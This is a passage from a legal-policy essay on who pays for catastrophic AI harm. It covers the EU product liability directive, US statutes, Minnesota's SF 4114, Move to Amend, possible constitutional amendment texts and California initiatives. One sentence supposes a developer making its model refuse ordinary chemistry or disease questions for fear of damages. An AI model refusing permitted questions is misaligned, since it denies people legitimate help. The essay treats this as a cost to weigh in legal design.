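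The directive makes it easier for a claimant to prove that a product was defective. If she presents enough evidence to make her case plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. If the developer refuses, the court must presume a defect. It must do the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered.

Another rule is especially useful in AI cases. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, the claimant need only show that the defect or effect is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

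Suppose the hospital attack happens in France and involves a model released in 2027. The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also contributed to the patient's injury. The main dispute would be whether a model that helps an attacker is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No court has decided what people are entitled to expect from a frontier model.

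If the patient won, neither a contract term nor national law could limit her compensation. The 1985 directive allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at €85 million. Divided among 400 patients, that would come to €212,500 each. The new directive forbids such caps, though it lets businesses divide the cost among themselves.

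Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would abolish its cap. The EU's highest court has held that people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on its old product liability law or seek compensation from the state for the delay. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

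A model marketed before that date will normally remain under the old rules, even if it is still in use afterward. Those rules don't clearly cover software. A substantial later modification could bring the model under the new rules.

### What the European rules leave out

The most important exception for frontier AI lets a developer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the general state of knowledge, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. But if a model developed a dangerous ability that no existing test could detect, the developer might owe nothing. Countries can remove this defense for particular kinds of products, but only under certain conditions. The ARCH Act doesn't include this defense.

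The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination, or damage to property used only for business. If an AI agent emptied a company's bank account, the company would need a different kind of claim.

Liability for bad advice may be another gap. An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble similarly says that information isn't a product. A chatbot developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information, though a claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

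The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model might therefore be exempt, but a company that built the model into a commercial product could still be liable for its defects.

A second proposal would have filled some of these gaps. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. These rules could have helped a job applicant who faced discrimination by an algorithm, for example.

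The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's own rules. The withdrawal left many victims without help in proving their cases, although it didn't create an immunity.

### Which statute removes which shield?

The table compares how the main proposals and the European directive would affect each shield. A bill might create a useful claim without removing any shield, as the CLAIM Act might for people injured by AI agents.

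| Shield | ARCH Act, as a state law | Federal proposals | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual disclaimer or cap | Removed | The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would void waivers and unreasonable limits | Removed for covered injuries |
| Indemnity from a business customer | Removed | The AI LEAD Act might leave it in place | Remains |
| Arbitration clause | Remains under federal law | The AI LEAD Act might remove it | Not addressed |
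| State or national immunity | Probably removed if it conflicts | Wouldn't limit a federal claim under the AI LEAD Act | Can't limit a claim under the directive |
| State or national damages cap | Probably remains | Wouldn't limit a federal claim under the AI LEAD Act | Can't limit a claim under the directive |
| Section 230 | Remains | The 2023 bill would have removed it for generative AI; Blackburn's draft and the Sunset Act would repeal it | Not applicable |
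| First Amendment defense | Remains | Remains | Not applicable |

Congress could combine the best parts of these proposals in one statute that creates a federal claim, voids indemnities, exempts the claim from arbitration, and provides that Section 230 and other federal immunities don't apply. In 2018, it made an exception to Section 230 for some sex-trafficking claims by ordinary vote.

Even that statute would leave the First Amendment defense in place. The AI LEAD Act contains a finding that it regulates products "without implicating expressive speech", but judges would decide that for themselves. Congress also could not abolish the due process limits on punitive damages.

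A later Congress could also repeal the statute, and a disaster might make that more likely. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a new federal law limited the airlines' liability to the insurance they carried. It applied to deaths that had already happened. Congress also set up a fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, but Congress could have chosen to pay less. After an AI catastrophe, lawmakers might similarly decide that a leading developer's bankruptcy would do the country too much harm.

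The European directive is somewhat better protected because no national parliament can repeal it alone, but EU institutions can amend it through their ordinary legislative process.

An American victim who has already sued could still lose her case because of a repeal. Congress could order judges to dismiss pending lawsuits, as it did with those of gun victims in 2005. Her award is secure only once the judgment is final, because the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress can't order federal courts to reopen final judgments.

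## What would a constitutional amendment add, and what would it cost?

Unlike a statute, a national amendment could stop a later Congress from giving AI developers immunity, and it could limit their free-speech defense. But a mistake in its wording would be very hard to correct, and a flat ban on immunity would also forbid compensation bargains like the one for nuclear power. A state amendment is much easier to pass but can't override federal law.

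No legislature or established scholar appears to have proposed a national amendment on AI liability. The closest proposal is *The KI Constitutional AI Governance Series* (Kavanagh, 2026), a self-published draft by the founder of a small Michigan company. It contains two amendments and two criminal statutes, which Kavanagh wrote in a single session. One of the amendments would impose strict liability for autonomous machines, with no exception for the military. It covers machines that exert physical force, such as cars and drones, so it might not apply to a model that hacks a hospital.

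The amendments that lawmakers have introduced deal with who has constitutional rights, not with who pays for harm.

### Minnesota's SF 4114

Minnesota's constitution guarantees that "all persons may freely speak, write and publish their sentiments on all subjects". The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4114* (2026) would have added a sentence stating that this right "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Voters would have decided on the amendment in November 2026.

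A bipartisan group of Minnesota lawmakers proposed the amendment in March, alongside bills on matters such as children's use of chatbots. One sponsor, the Democratic senator Erin Maye Quade, argued that AI programs are platforms built by people, not people themselves (Bomboy, 2026, *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*). She pointed to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the company raised a free-speech defense after a teenager's suicide, and asked whether Minnesotans wanted their constitution to protect a billionaire whose app encouraged a child to die.

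John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE told The Center Square, a news service, that AI is a tool whose makers and users keep their own right to speak. He worried that if lawmakers made an exception for AI, they could make one for other tools next. Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, objected that state constitutions are supposed to add to people's liberties, as Montana's does by granting a right to examine government documents.

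SF 4114 didn't define artificial intelligence, and its new sentence could have meant two different things. If it meant only that software has no rights of its own, it would have changed almost nothing. Character Technologies had relied on its users' rights, not its chatbot's. If it meant that words produced with AI lose their protection, it would have covered a leaflet a citizen drafted with a chatbot. Maye Quade's example and the critics' fears both depend on the second meaning.

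Neither meaning could have limited the First Amendment. The new sentence applied only to the right "provided in this section" of the state constitution, and a state can't take away a federal right. If a Minnesota family had sued over a chatbot's advice, the developer would have lost its state speech defense and raised the federal one instead. Losing the state defense would have made little difference, because the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to read the state's speech clause more broadly than the First Amendment in a 1999 case about anti-fur protesters at the Mall of America.

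Frazier goes too far in calling the proposal a flagrant violation of the U.S. Constitution. A state doesn't have to protect speech in its own constitution, so it would violate the First Amendment only if it used the exclusion to punish speech that the First Amendment protects. But Frazier is probably right that the amendment would have had little practical effect.

SF 4114 went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and track.mn's *SF4114* (2026) lists no later action. The legislature adjourned on May 18. According to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments*, the only amendment on the November ballot was about school funding.

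### Ending constitutional rights for corporations

Move to Amend, a national campaign group, proposes an amendment that would take all constitutional rights away from corporations and reserve them for "natural persons only", meaning human beings. Ordinary laws would determine what privileges a corporation has. The amendment would also require governments to regulate campaign spending, and it has a clause protecting freedom of the press. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington introduced the proposal, which is before the U.S. Congress as *H.J. Res. 54* (2025).

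The campaign originally targeted corporate money in elections. In a statement on AI, Move to Amend (2026) rejected the idea that AI systems could ever deserve constitutional rights. It also argued that companies can use their own rights to resist regulation even if no court ever treats AI as a person. It said that companies already describe limits on a model's output as censorship and demands for information about training as an unconstitutional search.

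H.J. Res. 54 would remove several of a developer's constitutional defenses. The company could no longer claim that its model's output was its own protected speech. It would also lose the due process right on which the Supreme Court bases its limits on punitive damages. If a statute allowed it, a court could then award the $100 billion that Weil's formula requires for the attack on 400 patients.

But some of the free-speech defense might survive. Users are people, so they would keep their right to receive information, and a court would have to decide whether a company with no rights of its own could invoke its users' rights. A developer might also claim to be part of the press. And because the amendment leaves corporate privileges to ordinary law, Congress could still grant AI developers immunity.

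The amendment would also affect many organizations that have nothing to do with AI, since charities, universities and unions are artificial entities too. In 1982 the Supreme Court reversed a damages award of about $1.25 million against the NAACP, a civil rights group, and others who had boycotted white merchants in Mississippi, holding that the First Amendment protected the peaceful boycott. Under H.J. Res. 54, the NAACP could not have raised that defense in its own name. Move to Amend answers such objections in *The "We the People" Amendment and Unintended Consequences* by saying that the known effects of corporate rights are the real danger. That may be a reason to limit the rights of corporations in general, but someone who only wants AI developers to pay for injuries doesn't need an amendment this broad.

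The proposal is a long way from passing. Legisletter, a website about bills in Congress, counts 72 supporters in the House, where it would need 290 votes if all 435 members voted. Move to Amend's *Strategic Plan to Pass the "We the People Amendment"* set the campaign's 2026 goals at 100 co-sponsors in the House and 25 in the Senate.

Alaska lawmakers considered a similar state amendment, HJR 31, in 2026. At a March hearing, one representative suggested adding that AI systems are not natural persons and that the legislature must regulate them. The legislature's lawyer said he knew of no court that had treated an AI program as a person, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary, *Committee debates denying personhood to AI in constitutional amendment* (2026). In April the committee approved HJR 31 without the AI language.

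The Greek government has proposed a constitutional clause requiring that AI serve human society, according to AP's *Greece, Birthplace of Democracy, Seeks to Put Humanity Ahead of AI* (2026). Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that in September the Greek parliament sent all the proposed revisions on to the next parliament, but none received 180 of the 300 votes. The constitution therefore requires 180 votes in the next parliament to adopt any of them. A general clause like this might influence judges, but it wouldn't establish whom an injured person can sue.

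### Two possible texts

An American amendment on AI liability could take two basic forms. A ban on immunity might read: "Neither Congress nor any state may bar or limit a claim against an AI developer for catastrophic harm that its system caused." A right to sue might read: "Anyone injured in a catastrophe that an AI system caused may recover full compensation from its developer, whether or not the developer was careless."

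Suppose Congress has barred suits over third-party misuse of AI, and an attacker then uses a model to injure 400 hospital patients. Under an amendment banning immunity nationwide, a judge would disregard that law, but the patients would still have to prove negligence. Under an amendment creating a right to sue, they would have to prove only that the model caused their injuries.

Both texts depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The drafters could write in a dollar threshold, but a fixed number becomes outdated. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than $20, a threshold unchanged since 1791. The drafters could instead let Congress define the term, as the Eighteenth Amendment did when it banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. Congress then set the limit at half a percent alcohol. But a Congress that wanted to protect AI developers could define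 a catastrophe as a loss above $1 trillion, and the ban on immunity would then have almost no effect. A sensible compromise would be to put a threshold in the amendment and let Congress lower it but not raise it.

Another weakness of the ban on immunity is that a legislature can defeat a claim without granting an immunity. It could give victims only 30 days to sue, or require them to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and judges would have to decide when such a rule amounts to a limit on the claim. The ban also wouldn't stop judges from ruling that a developer owes no duty to the victims of someone else's crime. A right to sue would avoid that problem by creating the claim.

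The ban would bind only legislatures, so it would not affect disclaimers, arbitration clauses or indemnities, but the right to sue would bind developers directly. This is unusual because most constitutional rights protect people only from the government, although the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, also applies to private parties.

An amendment creating a right to sue would have to make clear that victims can go to court without waiting for Congress to pass a statute, because the Supreme Court is reluctant to let people claim damages directly under the Constitution. The Court allowed three kinds of suits against federal officials between 1971 and 1980 and has refused every new kind since. Even with clear wording, the amendment would leave judges to work out the time limit for suing, the share each developer owes, and what happens when someone has altered the model. The ARCH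 Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill, needs pages of definitions and exceptions to deal with such questions.

A right to sue might not override contracts either, unless it did so expressly. The developer could argue that a paying customer had waived her right, and could use an indemnity clause to make a small company pay the 400 patients' awards. A national amendment could void such terms even in existing contracts. A state amendment could do less, because the Federal Arbitration Act would still protect arbitration clauses and the U.S. Constitution limits states' power to impair existing contracts. Courts allow some reasonable interference, but a state would be safer applying its amendment only to contracts signed afterward.

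### Would a new amendment defeat the free-speech defense?

The ban on immunity would leave the free-speech defense untouched, because that defense comes from the First Amendment and not from a legislature.

A national right to sue would have the same rank as the First Amendment, but it probably wouldn't override a developer's free-speech defense just because it was newer. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, gave states broad power over alcohol. Rhode Island relied on it to defend a ban on advertising liquor prices, but in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not reduce the protection of speech. To overcome a free-speech defense, a right to sue would have to mention that defense expressly.

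Developers would certainly raise it. NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed a Minnesota bill on chatbot liability partly because it would "chill lawful speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without First Amendment protection the government could dictate what models can and must say. That is a strong argument against a general exclusion like the one in SF 4114. It has less force against damages for a proven catastrophe, which wouldn't let officials order a model to express particular views. But a developer that feared ruinous damages might make its model refuse ordinary questions about chemistry or disease. An exception limited to specific help with weapons and to acts that a model carries out itself would do less harm to lawful speech.

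### The routes to an amendment

Article V of the U.S. Constitution sets the procedure for a national amendment. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote in each house, or two-thirds of the states (34) can require Congress to call a convention to propose one, though no such convention has ever met. Three-quarters of the states (38) must then ratify any proposed amendment.

State amendment procedures vary widely. In Minnesota, a blank answer on the ballot counts as a no. Wisconsin's governor cannot veto an amendment, though two successive legislatures must pass it (Ballotpedia, 2026). In some states, citizens can also use an initiative, a proposal that goes on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition. An initiative can propose an ordinary statute or, in fewer than 20 states, a constitutional amendment.

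| Route | Who has to approve it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| National amendment | Two-thirds of both houses, or a convention that 34 states request; then 38 states | The same bodies |
| Minnesota amendment | A majority of both houses, then a majority of everyone voting in the election | The legislature and voters together |
| Wisconsin amendment | A majority of both houses in two successive legislatures, then the voters | The legislature and voters together |
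| Tennessee amendment | A majority of both houses, two-thirds of both in the next legislature, then the voters | The legislature and voters together |
| California constitutional initiative | 874,641 signatures, then a majority of voters | The voters |
| California statutory initiative | 546,651 signatures, then a majority of voters | The voters, or the legislature if the initiative allows it |

A statutory initiative can include a right to sue. In October 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed one in California after the governor vetoed a bill on companion chatbots. The initiative would have let children who suffered actual harm from AI products collect up to $1 million in statutory damages, or three times their losses if that was more. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that between 72% and 79% of respondents in one poll wanted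 AI companies to be liable for various kinds of chatbot advice.

California's constitution generally requires voters' consent to change an initiative statute, unless the initiative itself allows changes without it. MultiState suggests that lawmakers could amend the measure after it took effect because it was a statute, but this rule would limit their power to do so. A statutory initiative in California can therefore protect victims from the state legislature nearly as well as a constitutional amendment, and it needs about 328,000 fewer signatures, though it would still rank below the state constitution.

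Most initiatives proposed in California fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that 19% of the 2,152 proposed since 1911 reached the ballot, and voters approved 35% of those. That is about 140 initiatives, or one in 15 of those proposed.

Companies can use initiatives too. By December 2025, OpenAI had filed a rival measure on chatbots, and if voters had passed both, the one with more votes would have become law. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on California's Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as contractors instead of employees. Voters passed it, and lawmakers can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote of each house. Like Texas's Proposition 12, which authorized damages caps, Proposition 22 shows that a well-funded industry can entrench its own protection.

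### Why put the rule beyond Congress's reach?

The main argument for a national amendment is that an AI catastrophe may be years away, and a promise to its victims has to last until then. Congress could repeal a statute just after the disaster, when the victims would be grieving or injured and the company would already have lobbyists in Washington. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

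A ban on immunity would also change what companies do before a disaster. If Congress could not excuse developers, they would have less reason to lobby for an exemption and more reason to spend money on safety or insurance. Investors and insurers would know that nobody could cancel the liability later. Since Congress has never given AI developers an immunity, a ban adopted now would not take one away.

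These advantages depend on wording that clearly binds the legislature, which the Indian Supreme Court's rule in *M.C. Mehta* lacked.

Industry lobbying is also a reason not to rely on an amendment, because Article V gives opponents many chances to block one. An amendment fails if 13 states refuse to ratify it, and one legislative chamber is usually enough to block ratification in a state. An industry strong enough to win immunity from Congress could probably persuade one chamber in each of 13 states. If two-thirds of Congress and 38 states did want to hold developers liable, Congress would be unlikely to pass an immunity that year, so the amendment would matter only later, after that agreement had faded.

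Delay is another drawback. The states ratified the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in about 100 days in 1971, but few proposals have such broad support. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment allowing it to regulate child labor, but only 28 states ever ratified it. The Supreme Court made the amendment unnecessary in 1941 by reading Congress's existing powers more broadly. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and Frazier, the critic of SF 4114, have argued that Article V itself needs amending. In a letter on a Yale law journal's blog, they write that some constitutional changes should come only by amendment, and that the current procedure stands in the way.

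Passing a statute can be much quicker than amending the Constitution. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that calls for strict controls on the most powerful AI, argues that lawmakers can clarify liability for the riskiest systems immediately and develop detailed standards over time. Lawmakers could also fix a statute that turned out badly. Prohibition lasted almost 14 years before it was repealed, and an amendment based on a wrong prediction about how AI would develop might last just as long.

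### The bargains that a ban would rule out

A flat ban on immunity would forbid some arrangements that help victims. Trout's plan for AI, for example, includes a cap on liability. *Keep the Future Human* would treat uncontrollable AI as abnormally dangerous but offer safe harbors to developers that showed their systems were safe. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests a liability shield for developers that train their models on principles the public has helped to write. The ban could make all three unconstitutional in cases of catastrophic harm, depending on how the drafters defined a limit on claims.

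Suppose the developer whose model injured the 400 patients has $1 billion in assets and no insurance, and the patients have lost $2.4 billion. With unlimited liability, they could collect an average of $2.5 million each, probably after years in court. Now suppose the industry had agreed to guarantee $1.8 billion for any such disaster in exchange for a cap at that amount. The patients would get an average of $4.5 million each, but the ban would have prevented that deal.

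The ban would still let Congress require $1.8 billion of insurance without capping liability. The patients could then collect the insurance and take the remaining $600 million from the developer's assets. So the ban would hurt victims only if insurers or other developers refused to contribute without a cap. That is a real possibility, as the nuclear industry showed, but no one has tested it for AI.

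The drafters could allow a cap if the law gave victims a reliable substitute of similar value. That rule would permit Trout's plan and forbid SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill that offered victims nothing. But judges would have to decide whether $4.5 million from a fund is an adequate substitute for a $6 million claim. The U.S. Supreme Court has avoided a similar question about due process since 1917. Judges might approve a very low cap, or strike down a good compensation program just when victims needed it.

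The drafters could instead let Congress limit liability by a two-thirds vote of each house. When Minnesota lawmakers wrote their school funding amendment, they disagreed over whether a two-thirds vote of both houses should be enough to change the payments to schools later, according to the Minnesota House's *Conference committee strikes agreement on proposed school funding constitutional amendment*. The text they sent to voters leaves those payments to ordinary law.

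Past votes in Congress suggest how a two-thirds rule might work for AI. The House passed the gun industry's immunity in 2005 by 283 votes to 144, two votes short of two-thirds, so the rule would have blocked it. But after the September 11 attacks in 2001, the House voted 356 to 54 and the Senate 96 to 1 to limit the airlines' liability. The rule would not have stopped that law, which Congress passed in the kind of emergency that an AI catastrophe would create.
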